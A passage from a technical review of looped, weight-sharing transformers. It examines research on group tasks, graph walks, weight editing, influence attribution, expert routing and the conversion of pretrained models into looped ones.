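Zhang and colleagues conclude that reusing weights gives models a helpful bias. With equal parameter counts, the untied model was worst on S₄, and on A₅ only the models with one or two sets of weights learned anything useful. But the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so the untied model had to be about 3.5 times narrower than the tied one, and this may have hurt it more than the lack of sharing. With equal widths, the fully tied model was worst on both groups. Two sets of weights beat one in every column of the table. The table gives only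 accuracy, so it doesn't show which algorithm the partly tied models use.

A study of graph walks suggests that the training settings matter too. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) compared a four-layer block looped eight times with an ordinary 32-layer model of the same width. At one learning rate, the looped model learned the task with all five seeds and the ordinary model with none. At a lower rate, the ordinary model learned it with four of the five seeds. Tying the layers seems to have let the model learn the task over a wider range of settings, but the task could be learned without it.

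Success also depends heavily on the seed. Only eight of 22 models learned A₅ from scratch with one loop per position, and most of the rest never got past the second position. No model learned S₅ under the standard training schedule. The obstacle seems to be the size of the multiplication table, which has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries for S₅ and 3,600 for A₅. When Zhang and colleagues first trained a larger model on pairs of operations until it could reproduce the table, all ten seeds learned S₅. A₅ and S₅ are equally hard in the complexity-theoretic sense, so that kind of difficulty can't explain why some models learned A₅ but none learned S₅ under the standard schedule.

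Once a model had learned the algorithm, it could adapt to a different number of loops. Four A₅ models with a speed of 1 all succeeded at a speed of about 2 after further training on the tighter logarithmic schedule, and four S₄ models slowed from 2.4 to 1.2. But forcing models to work serially by revealing one operation per loop failed on every group task where the researchers tried it.

### Predicting which models handle longer inputs

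If the frontier is the real mechanism, measuring it at training lengths should help predict accuracy on longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of 16 models, where the models in each set differed only in seed. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on longer inputs.

| Measured at up to 32 positions | S₄ | A₅ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a 32-position input the frontier covers | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
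| Frontier speed | 0.87 | – | 0.38 |
| Similarity of states in neighbouring loops | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of Jacobians in neighbouring loops | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |

The frontier measures did best in all three sets. This is unsurprising, because covering a 32-position input is almost the same as solving it, and models that solve the longest training inputs can be expected to do better on longer ones. The similarity measures were also useful on A₅, where they separated models that were still computing from models that had stopped without learning the task. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only after the state has settled. The paper's main text gives the longer inputs as 64 and 128 positions, but its appendix gives 32 and 64, which would include a length from training.

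The same pattern appeared on an established benchmark of running parity. Two of four models trained on 32-bit inputs also solved nearly all 128-bit inputs, but none of the four solved any 256-bit inputs. The largest model in the study has about 25 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the smaller Ouro model. Zhang and colleagues did not measure convergence time in Ouro or Huginn, which would be difficult on natural text because the correct value at each step is usually unknown.

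### Editing weights that every loop uses

Researchers who find where a model stores or computes something often want to change it there, but this can fail even in ordinary models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. They located each fact by adding noise to its subject, restoring the original activations around one layer at a time, and checking whether the right answer returned. They then rewrote the fact by editing a single MLP matrix. The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8%.

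Weight tying adds another difficulty, because an edit to a shared matrix acts in every loop. Zhang and colleagues disturbed the MLP weights that seemed to matter most in particular loops. The damage was no greater in those loops than in others, and it built up as the model ran. They conclude that locating a computation in the states can't guide weight edits in a looped model, even in principle.

An edit to shared weights acts in every loop, but it needn't have the same effect in each one. In the switching rule described earlier, changing the part that halves the number would affect only loops with the label "halve". In a transformer, an edit to weights that respond to one kind of state could be just as selective. Finding such weights requires knowing which states occur in which loops, so research on the states could still help.

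*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) measured how far the effects of an edit spread in small models trained on invented facts. Suppose a model has learned that Anna's boss is Ben and that Ben lives in Oslo. If an edit makes Carla Anna's boss, the model should also change its answer about where Anna's boss lives. In a looped model, every edit changed the direct answer, but only 4% to 30% of the two-step answers changed correctly, even though later loops use the same edited weights. The figure was 0% to 3% for an ordinary model and 71% to 96% for models with a separate memory that several layers or loops read from, whether or not the models looped. The difference seems to come from storing each fact in one identifiable place that later computation looks up again.

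Niu's looped model with a memory also shows why findings about looped models have to name the loop as well as the layer. Switching off the part of memory that held a fact in only the first loop left recall at 38% to 94%, depending on the seed. Switching it off in all loops left recall at 2% to 46%. Saying that this part of memory "stores the fact" is consistent with both results but doesn't predict either. To edit a single loop, an engineer would have to give it a separate copy of the weights, and the model would then no longer be fully tied.

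Edits that affect all loops can still be useful. In *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved Ouro-1.4B without training it. They made every MLP update 10% larger in all loops. An AI agent then found that reducing the output scores of five tokens, all spellings of "wait" and "hmm", made the model express doubt about its answers less often. Average accuracy on two maths tests rose from 64.7% to 71.8% with four loops, and from 48.5% to 57.5% with eight. The only targeted part of this edit, the change to the token scores, is in the output layer, outside the loops.

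### Dividing a training example's influence among loops

Another way to study shared weights is to ask which training examples shaped them. An existing method, TracIn, estimates how much training on example z helped with a test example z′. It compares the gradients of their losses, which show how each weight would have to change to raise the loss:

influence(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓₖ(z) · ∇ℓₖ(z′)

The sum runs over saved versions of the model from different points in training, and ηₖ is the learning rate at version k. If the gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′, and the influence is positive.

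In a looped model, the gradient for a shared weight is a sum of one contribution per loop. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to divide the influence score among the loops. Suppose each loop multiplies the state by w and adds 1. If the state starts at 1 and w = 2, it becomes 3 and then 7. If w increases by a small amount δ, the state after loop 1 increases by δ, which loop 2 doubles to 2δ. The increase in w also adds 3δ in loop 2, because the state entering that loop is 3. The total change is 5δ, with 2δ from loop 1 and 3δ from loop 2.

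Kaissis and colleagues replace the test example's gradient in the TracIn formula with the part of that gradient that comes from one loop. This gives one influence score per loop, and the scores add up exactly to the TracIn score. A training example that helps in an early loop and hurts equally in a late one has a total influence of zero, so its effects are visible only in the separate scores.

The researchers first tried the method on a looped model that computes parity. On the input 0101…, the influence rose and fell every four loops, and the model's state moved through a cycle of four clusters. One would expect this from a model that reads one digit per loop, because the pair of current digit and parity so far takes four values before it repeats: (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). When they replaced the output layer with a table that assigns a parity to each cluster, the table was always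 right on alternating inputs and about 93% right on random inputs of 40 digits.

The results for Sudoku are less clear. Harder puzzles benefited more from extra loops, and Kaissis and colleagues report that training examples influenced these puzzles for longer. But the second half of the 32 loops accounted for nearly the same share of influence on easy test puzzles (24.0% to 24.9%) as on hard ones (24.3% to 25.3%).

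In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, the last loop usually accounted for at least half of the influence on maths word problems, however many loops the model ran, from two to 16. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model may keep an internal count of its loops, since it seems to detect which ones are the last.

A state that settles would produce the same pattern even if the model kept no count of its loops. Suppose each loop halves the effect of any earlier change to the state. A change to the weights then has its full effect through the last loop, half as much through the loop before, a quarter through the one before that, and so on. The last loop accounts for about half the total in a run of any length. Its high score would reflect how quickly the effects of earlier changes fade, and most of the useful computation could still happen in the early loops.

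## Graph walks and how shared weights do different work in different loops

In the group models, the frontier advanced at a nearly constant speed, so one description covered every loop. Wu and colleagues trained small models to follow arrows through a graph, and in some of these models the loops do different things within a single run. Some loops advance one node, some advance two, and some leave the answer unchanged. The researchers then froze the layers and made the next loop advance one node or two by changing only the state that entered it.

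### Loops that advance one node, two nodes or none

Each input lists the arrows of a ten-node graph, then gives a start node and a number of steps. Every node has one arrow leaving it and one arriving. The models loop a two-layer block either six or eight times. Training used questions of one to eight steps and scored only the answer after the last loop.

Wu and colleagues then asked for eight steps, applied the output layer after every loop, and found the most common readout across 5,120 runs of each model. The table converts their figures into steps from the start.

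| Model | Loop 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight loops, seed 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Eight loops, seed 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight loops, seed 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight loops, seed 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Six loops, seed 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – | – |

Five of the twelve eight-loop models advanced one node at a time, like seed 1. Seed 11 advanced one node in some loops and two in others, then kept the same answer for the last two loops.

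These readouts alone don't prove that the loops perform different operations. They are the most common answers over many runs, and they may lag behind what the state contains. Seed 0 seems to jump seven nodes in loop 6, but its two layers probably didn't follow seven arrows in one pass. It's more likely that earlier loops had made progress that the output layer couldn't decode.

Sesodia and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in an ordinary 32-layer model that had learned a similar task. On four-step questions, their probes could not decode any node after the starting one in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became decodable between layers 26 and 30. In a looped model, the nodes became decodable a few layers apart, and the answer was decodable by virtual layer 16.

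### Steering a frozen loop

To test whether the entering state determines what a loop does, Wu and colleagues let a six-loop model (seed 6) work on an eight-step question and kept its state after the last loop, h₆. Call the correct answer u. They froze the model and trained a linear map J to change the state before one extra loop:

h₇ = F(J(h₆))

F is the shared block. One version of J was trained to make the extra loop output the node after u, and another to make it output the node two steps after u. Both versions start from the same h₆ and use the same F. The experiment resembles changing the label in the switching rule without changing the weights.

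On new graphs, an extra loop without a map reached the next node in 48.2% of cases. The one-step map raised this to 99.6%, and the two-step map reached its own target in 98.2%.

J might find the next nodes itself. It acts on each token's vector separately, so it can't look up an arrow at another position. But six loops have already moved information between tokens, so the answer token's state might already contain the next nodes in a form that J only has to decode. To check this, the researchers read the output after J but before F. When they applied two maps in a row, with an extra loop after each, the final answer was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% when they read it just before the last loop. The frozen block is therefore needed to get the right answer, although it could still be decoding an answer that J had prepared.

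Wu and colleagues trained each map for a single extra loop, and the maps become less accurate when reused. Applying the one-step map twice gave the right node in 93.6% of cases, but applying it a third time lowered accuracy to 56.3%. The two-step map was 23.6% accurate at its third use. Random mixtures of the two maps were 10.1% accurate at the eighth use, which is no better than guessing among ten nodes. Repeating u would have scored 17.1%, because long walks on a small graph sometimes return to u.

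The order of the maps also matters. Moving one step and then two should reach the same node as moving two and then one, but accuracy was 65% in one order and 75% in the other. A steered loop evidently leaves the state in a different form from the one the next map was trained on.

### Where attention reads and what it retrieves

To separate where a head reads (its pattern) from what it retrieves (its values), Wu and colleagues copied activations from a donor run into a recipient run on a different graph. Both runs used the one-step map.

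Suppose the donor run has reached node C, and its graph contains the arrow C→D. The recipient run has reached node A, and its graph contains A→B and C→E.

| Used in the recipient run | Arrow the head reads | Graph that supplies the values | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own pattern and values | the one leaving A | recipient's | B |
| Donor's pattern, own values | the one leaving C | recipient's | E |
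| Donor's complete head output | the one leaving C | donor's | D |

The answer E is especially informative because it requires both the donor's location and the recipient's graph, so neither run would produce it alone. Copying the pattern of one selected head gave E in 77.8% of cases, and copying the head's output gave D in 80.9%. The E answers also weaken the worry about J, because the steered loop must still be reading arrows from the graph. The figures are averages over three six-loop models. The researchers chose these models because their readouts advanced by both one and two nodes, so the results may not represent six-loop models in general.

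The researchers repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B with a graph walk written in English. Ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" describe a cycle, and the question asks who has the letter after a given number of steps. They first fine-tuned the released model on questions of one to four steps, then froze it and trained a map on questions of one to eight steps. The map acts before loops 2, 3 and 4. Copying the patterns of 16 heads in the last loop gave the equivalent of E in 71.1% of 256 cases, and copying their outputs gave the equivalent of D in 93.8%.

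They also copied patterns between steered and unsteered runs on the same input. Ouro's questions here asked for eight steps.

| Run | Graph models, one-step accuracy | Ouro, correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 39.2% | 0 |
| Unsteered, with steered patterns | 61.6% | 248 |
| Steered | 99.7% | 251 |
| Steered, with unsteered patterns | 68.1% | 0 |

In Ouro, copying the attention patterns of 16 heads was enough to reproduce almost all of steering's effect. Copying only the steered values produced no correct answers, nor did copying patterns from another loop, other heads or an unrelated graph.

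These results show that the answer depends on where the heads read, but they are weaker evidence of how the model chose that place. By loop 4, the steered run has probably computed most of the route, so its attention may already point at the sentence that names the answer. Copying the pattern would then give the unsteered run the result of the eight-step computation without making it do that computation. Patterns from an unrelated graph fail, which fits this explanation, because a general instruction to go further should work on any graph.

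The same limit applies to the most direct test of switching. In the graph models, copying second-layer patterns from a two-step run into a one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the other direction raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Perhaps the block's first layer has already moved to the next node in the two-step run, so its second layer reads a different arrow. The remaining failures suggest that other parts of the state matter too.

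### Does the map select a computation or add one?

J could be selecting an operation the frozen layers had already learned or supplying part of a new one. Wu and colleagues investigated this with five matched pairs of eight-loop models. The models in each pair started from the same weights and trained on the same examples, all of which required eight steps. One model's loss covered only the final answer, while the other's also rewarded it for being one node further along after each loop. They then trained separate maps to make an extra loop stay at the answer, advance one node or advance two.

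| Loss during training | Map | Stay | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Every step | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Final answer only | Trained for the target | 100% | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every step | Trained for the target | 100% | 100% | 13.2% |

Models trained on single steps were easy to steer to one step but hard to steer to two. In all five pairs, the model trained only on the final answer did better at two steps. This suggests that J does not supply the whole computation, since the model's training should have mattered much less if it did.

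The six-loop models show a similar pattern. Seeds 3, 5 and 7 normally advanced two nodes per loop. In these models, applying the two-step map twice worked in 85% to 98% of cases, but applying the one-step map twice worked in only 18% to 23%. For seed 6, which normally mixed one-node and two-node steps, the rates were 68% for the two-step map and 94% for the one-step map.

This is good evidence that J depends on what the layers have learned, but it doesn't show that J adds nothing. In another test, Ouro had to remove neighbouring opposites such as "hot cold" from a list of words, one pair at a time, and name the pair removed at a given step. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on the final answer and another on every step, using only the first four removals. Neither copy could answer questions about removals five to eight. A map trained on those questions raised accuracy to 98.0% for the final-answer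 copy and 7.8% for the stepwise copy. The contrast again favours selection, but it rests on one model of each kind, and a map that raises accuracy from 0% to 98% may well have contributed something itself.

A map can also work over many loops if it is used repeatedly during training. In a model that had learned to apply up to three relations in a row, one map raised accuracy on sequences of four to 16 relations from 2.5% to 99.9%. Accuracy was still 85.7% at 19 relations but near chance at 25 or more.

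### Labels that models learn for themselves

Steering shows that a state can redirect a loop, but the experimenters supply the map J. Liang and colleagues found that looped models can learn comparable labels without such a map. They studied two designs that start with an entity and apply a list of relations to it.

The design with moving attention, described earlier, keeps the current entity at the answer position, and the state at each relation changes after the model uses it. Liang and colleagues computed the average difference between the "live" state before use and the "consumed" state after. At the fourteenth position, beyond the lengths used in training, they replaced a live state with its consumed version, and accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the average difference restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same magnitude had no effect. The relation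 never changed, so the direction acts as a label for whether the relation is due.

In the other design, the entities move along the list, each appearing at the position of the relation that produced it. An entity that has been in the state for several loops can become unusable even though it is still readable. In one test, the output layer still decoded such an "aged" entity correctly 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for the next step had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a "fresh" direction brought the score back to 0.698. A probe or logit lens would detect the entity in both cases but would not show whether the next loop can use it.

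*One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026) studies a transformer that uses the same weights to update two states while solving Sudoku puzzles and mazes. One state came to hold a complete proposed solution, and the other held local uncertainty. This division appeared only when the model's two kinds of update were distinguishable, either because only one received the input or because a special token marked them.

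### Combining facts stored in the weights

The graph models read their arrows from the prompt, whereas in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models to combine facts stored in the weights. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", for example, the model must retrieve John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then look up his spouse. In an ordinary transformer, the fact about the spouse may be stored only in early layers, which have already run by the time the model retrieves Lennon. A looped model can run those layers again to look up the spouse.

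Kohli and colleagues excluded 5% of the facts from all two-step training questions, although the models learned each of these facts separately. A four-layer block looped twice eventually learned to combine the held-out facts, while an ordinary eight-layer model never did. The ordinary model did find the bridge entity for these facts, but only from about layer 7.

To test whether the bridge mattered, they corrupted the starting entity and the first relation, then, at one depth, restored the original state at the first relation's position. In the looped model, restoring it at any layer of the first loop helped recover the final answer. The next loop can then apply the same stored knowledge to a new entity.

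Looping doesn't guarantee this. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports a two-loop model in which the bridge entity was available before loop 2, yet accuracy on unfamiliar combinations was far from perfect.

Massoli and colleagues later used ten-step chains to test a six-loop model from Kohli and colleagues' study. They replaced only the part of the state that a probe associated with the current entity, at one token position. Later entities and the final answer changed to match the replacement. When the replacement came from a chain that reached the same entity by another route and had the same remaining relations, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. Later loops therefore depend on which entity the state contains and hardly at all on how the model reached it.

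Kohli and colleagues also used patching to discover that a model with high accuracy was ignoring most of the chain. In an early version of their data, they trained models on chains of up to 40 steps and found high accuracy even at 80. They took a 60-step question and replaced the model's state with its state from another question, one token position and one layer of one loop at a time. Only changes near the end of the list of relations had much effect.

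It could do so because some relations led from several entities to the same one, so over a long chain the last few relations could almost determine the answer. Kohli and colleagues then made every relation one-to-one, which removes this shortcut, as groups do. Models trained on up to 12 steps could still solve chains of up to 19 when they ran extra loops, but too many loops made their answers worse.

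### Different experts in different loops

Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If a model loops such a layer, the router's choices directly show which of the shared weights each loop uses. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) points out that a shared router can choose different experts in different loops because its input changes.

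In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) ran a stack of eight layers twice, with two of eight experts active per token. In seven of the layers, 25% to 53% of tokens got two entirely different experts in the second loop, and 4% to 14% got the same two. In layer 7, 37% got the same two. Independent random choices would give entirely different pairs 54% of the time and identical pairs 4% of the time, so a change of experts doesn't by itself show that the loops do usefully different work.

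Huang and colleagues tested this on a Huginn-style model with 25 experts per layer and eight loops. The top expert for a token changed between neighbouring loops 49.4% of the time. They then forced loops 2 to 8 to use the experts chosen in loop 1, while letting the model adjust how much weight each one received. Accuracy fell on all six tests, by 11.2 points on MMLU and by 1.0 to 9.6 points on the others. The changes of expert therefore contribute to the model's answers, though some of the drop may come from forcing combinations of states and experts that never occurred in training. Training a model with this restriction from the start would show how much.

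He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Beyond Twice*, report the opposite problem. In a nine-loop model with a shared router, each expert's share of the work was almost the same in every loop, which they call "expert selection collapse". However, their similarity measure compares total workloads, which don't change if one token moves from expert A to B while another moves from B to A. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the different experts that each token uses. With two experts per loop, a token that uses A and B in one loop and B and C in the next has used three different experts, which gives a score of 3/2 = 1.5.

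The selections may really have been more uniform in He and colleagues' model. Their design scales down every layer's update, so the state may change too little between loops for a shared router to select different experts. They solved the problem by giving each loop its own router while still sharing the experts. The model is therefore no longer fully tied, and differences between loops can also come from the routers, not only from the state.

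## Ordinary models converted to repeated layers

After training an ordinary model, engineers can make it repeat its layers or share weights between them. Experiments with models trained from scratch show why the converted model can still work even if the original layers were not all doing much the same thing.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) compared a few layers run once, the same layers looped, and a full stack of separate layers on three tasks. The first was adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. In the second, p-hop induction, the model started at the end of a 256-letter sequence and repeatedly jumped to an earlier copy of the current letter, then to the letter after it. The third was symbolic school maths, with all arithmetic modulo 7.

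| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% (12 layers) |
| Making 32 jumps | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Symbolic maths | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

The match was weaker in language models. Saunshi and colleagues trained variants of a 24-layer, 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. In the next table, closed-book questions test remembered facts, open-book questions come with a passage, and the puzzles include tracing variables through assignments such as a = 1, b = a.

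| Layers | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths word problems | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 separate | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 separate | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4, looped six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping 12 layers twice closed only about a third of the gap to the 24-layer model in perplexity and closed-book question answering, but the looped model beat the 24-layer model on maths and puzzles.

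### Three explanations for successful sharing

Suppose an ordinary model has two layers. The first doubles its input and the second multiplies the result by 8, so together they multiply by 16. A single layer that multiplies by 4 can replace both if it runs twice, even though neither original layer multiplied by 4. If the task is only to determine whether the result is positive, running the doubling layer twice would also work, although it would multiply the input by 4 instead of 16.

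Sharing layers can succeed because the original layers computed similar functions, because retraining found one function that can replace several, or because the task didn't depend on the original layers' differences. To test whether the original layers were similar, an experimenter has to replace one layer's weights with another's without retraining. Sun and colleagues replaced Llama2's middle layers with copies of the centre one without retraining, and scores soon fell to chance.

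Saunshi and colleagues' addition and jumping tasks are the clearest examples of tasks that don't need different layers, because each can be solved by repeating one operation. But the looped models that solved them were trained from scratch, as ALBERT was, so their success doesn't show that the ordinary models' layers were alike.

### Converting a trained model

A conversion has up to four steps. The engineer chooses which layers to keep, sets the starting weights of the shared layers, adds small corrections at each depth if strict sharing does too much damage, and retrains the model.

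*Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (Bae, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) converted Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers, into a model with nine layers that run twice. The paper compared starting weights taken from the first nine layers, from nine layers spaced through the original model, and from averages of each pair of layers that would share weights. Spaced layers worked best when both passes used exactly the same weights, and averages worked best when corrections let the weights differ between passes.

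In the two-layer example, averaging 2 and 8 gives 5, and running that layer twice multiplies by 25 instead of 16. Retraining could change the 5 to a 4, or the 5 could stay, with 3 subtracted from it on the first pass and added to it on the second, which restores the original layers exactly.

Bae and colleagues apply the same idea to weight matrices. If W′ is a shared matrix, the matrix used at depth l is

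Wₗ = W′ + BₗAₗ

where Bₗ and Aₗ are thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how much the correction can change. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, a correction of rank 64 has about 6% as many numbers as the matrix itself, and one of rank 512 has half as many. Each correction starts as the best approximation, at the chosen rank, to the difference between the original layer and the shared one. Retraining then adjusts all the weights.

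| Version of Gemma | Layer weights | Further training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.99 billion | none | 61.7% |
| Original, retrained | 1.99 billion | 15 billion tokens | 60.1% |
| Strictly shared | 0.99 billion | 15 billion tokens | 51.7% |
| Original, retrained | 1.99 billion | 60 billion tokens | 58.6% |
| Shared, with rank-512 corrections | 1.60 billion | 60 billion tokens | 58.4% |

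Retraining lowered Gemma's accuracy even when its layers stayed separate, probably because the new text was worse than the original training data. Compared with a separate-layer model given the same amount of retraining, the model with strict sharing scored 8.4 points lower and the version with corrections scored only 0.2 points lower. But the version with corrections kept 80% of the layer weights and, unlike the retrained original, was also trained to imitate the full-size model's predictions.

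### What the corrections reveal

The need for corrections is evidence that the layers have different roles. If one function worked equally well at both depths, letting the weights differ would not help. In versions of Gemma that could stop early, accuracy was 54.0% both without corrections and with rank-64 corrections, but rose to 56.2% at rank 512. Starting the corrections from the original layers' differences also gave up to 6.5 points more than starting them at zero, so those differences were useful.

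The corrections also add weights, which weakens the evidence. At rank 512 they add about 0.6 billion, more than half the number in the shared block. A fairer comparison would give another model the same number of extra weights but use them identically in both passes. If the version with separate corrections still did better, the benefit would have to come from treating the two depths differently.

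### Dropping layers and healing the rest

*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* describes a conversion without per-depth corrections. The researchers kept the first four of TinyLlama's 22 layers as the prelude, layers 11 to 18 as the core and the last four as the coda. They removed the other six, which left about 73% of the parameters, and added a matrix that combines the core's state with the injected input. During training, they gradually raised the number of loops.

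Some models first trained on 26 billion tokens of educational web text in a "healing" phase. All the models then trained on 26 billion tokens of web text, general instruction data and maths.

| Model | Healing phase | ARC-Easy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted, 32 loops | No | 52.7% | 39.4% | 52.0% |
| Converted, 32 loops | Yes | 65.2% | 44.8% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 61.2% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
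| Ordinary | Yes | 62.5% | 44.4% | 45.2% |

Healing raised the converted model's score on ARC-Easy by 12.5 points but the ordinary model's by only 1.3, so most of this gain came from recovering ability lost in the conversion. Healing didn't improve performance on maths.

This is good evidence that a smaller set of repeated layers can replace a larger set of separate ones after retraining, but it isn't evidence that the six missing layers did nothing or resembled the remaining ones. The eight core layers stay distinct from one another, and Blayney and colleagues found that the core of a similarly converted Llama still goes through the original model's middle stages.

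The original weights are still a valuable starting point. A test with Llama 3.2 1B compared a converted model with one that had the same looped design but random starting weights. After 120 billion tokens, the random version was far behind, and the researchers estimated that it would need at least 950 billion to catch up.

Ordinary models can also be converted with smaller changes. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, converted Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained it on intermediate results until it completed one step of a task per loop. Training only 6 million added parameters, with the original weights frozen, gave 83.8% accuracy, while training all 180 million parameters in the repeated block gave 84.0%. The frozen layers could therefore perform most of the computation a repeated step required, although the added parameters may have supplied part of the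 new operation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a conversion with no separate parameters for each loop and only one learned number, which sets how much of the input to mix in.

### Does the loop itself help?

A converted model can improve just because it received more training. To control for this, *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) compared looped models with matching models trained on the same data without a loop. The table gives average accuracy on two maths tests after a short fine-tune on 100 million tokens.

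| Qwen3.5 model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model clearly benefited. Part of its gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run out of tokens. A rule that forces the model to finish raised the unlooped version's score to about 54%, but the looped version stayed ahead when both used the rule.

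The two larger models could repeat a quarter of their layers with no significant loss, but also with no gain. Tolerating repetition doesn't show that the repeated layers refine an answer, because training may only have made the extra pass harmless. Sukthanker and Cameron used at most about 0.5 billion tokens for these fine-tunes and their longer ones, while the successful conversions they list used tens of billions. Their result therefore doesn't rule out gains from longer training. One of those conversions, *Encode, Think, Decode*, keeps every layer and trains the model to repeat only a few that seem important for reasoning.

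### Sharing experts but not attention

In ALBERT, sharing the MLP did more damage than sharing attention. *Tying the Loop* (Jaggi, 2026) found a different pattern in mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch. One model has 32 layers, and the first two and last two each have their own weights. The middle 28 form two groups, each of which repeats a pair of layers seven times.

| What the repeated layers share | Parameters | Increase in loss |
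|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 488 million | – |
| Experts | 186 million | 0.037 |
| Experts and attention | 161 million | 0.080 |
| Experts, attention and router | 161 million | 0.079 |

Sharing the experts removed 302 million parameters and raised the loss by 0.037. Sharing attention as well removed only another 25 million but raised the loss by 0.043. Jaggi concludes that attention is what keeps the layers distinct. This may be right for these models, but Jaggi did not test sharing attention alone. A shared pool of experts is also more flexible than ALBERT's single MLP, because each token uses only eight of the 32 experts and can use different ones at each depth.

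When attention was also shared, giving each layer its own router reduced the rate at which layers in a group chose the same top expert from 73% to 16%, but surprisingly, the loss hardly changed. Layers can evidently behave differently without this improving the model.

In a larger model, sharing experts among groups of four layers cut the parameter count from 7.12 billion to 3.50 billion. Average accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 47.4% without sharing. These models trained on only 15.7 billion tokens, and the missing parameters might matter more after longer training. In smaller models, Jaggi used the saved parameters to add more experts to the shared pools, and the loss fell below that of an unshared model of the same size. The number of MLP weights seems to matter more than whether each layer has its own, both here and in the translation result, where one wide MLP beat twelve separate ones.

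### Repeating layers without retraining

Retraining changes the layers that researchers want to learn about. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* by repeating the middle layers of released models without changing any weights. Plain repetition usually made the models perform worse. In one test, running a block six times lowered average accuracy on 16 tasks from 55.6% to 37.9%.

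Their method takes smaller steps. If g(x) is the block's normal output for state x, each of K passes computes

x(k+1) = x(k) + (g(x(k)) − x(k)) / K

Suppose the block halves the distance to 8 and the state starts at 0. One normal pass gives 4, and two plain passes give 4 and then 6. Two damped passes give 2 and then 3.5. The damped method ends near the normal output of 4 instead of continuing towards 8. The final version ends even closer, because it averages the result with the normal output.

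Chen and colleagues justify this by treating the block as one coarse step along a continuous path, which smaller steps should follow more accurately. But the later layers were trained on the output of the coarse step, so following the path more accurately won't necessarily help. In the paper's toy network, two damped passes gave a smaller error (0.36) than two plain ones (2.88), but a larger error than the normal network (0.015).

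Repeating layers brought modest gains in real models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 57.1% to 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Of 45 combinations of model and test, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points and 12 changed by less than that. The largest gains may partly reflect selection, since the paper presents the best configuration for each model family. When Chen and colleagues fixed the settings in advance for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points on eight tests. Sukthanker and Cameron found no significant gain on two maths tests when they looped Qwen3-8B without training.

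The effect also depended on which layers were repeated. In Qwen3-1.7B, damped repetition of the middle four layers raised average accuracy by 0.55 points, but repeating the middle six lowered it by 0.82. Repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7 points.

These experiments show that some middle layers can process their own output if the state doesn't change much. They don't show that neighbouring layers compute similar functions, because no layer takes another's place. The failure of plain repetition is evidence against the idea that the block is a refinement step that stopped too early. If it were, a second full pass should have improved the answer, unless the later layers couldn't use the improved state.

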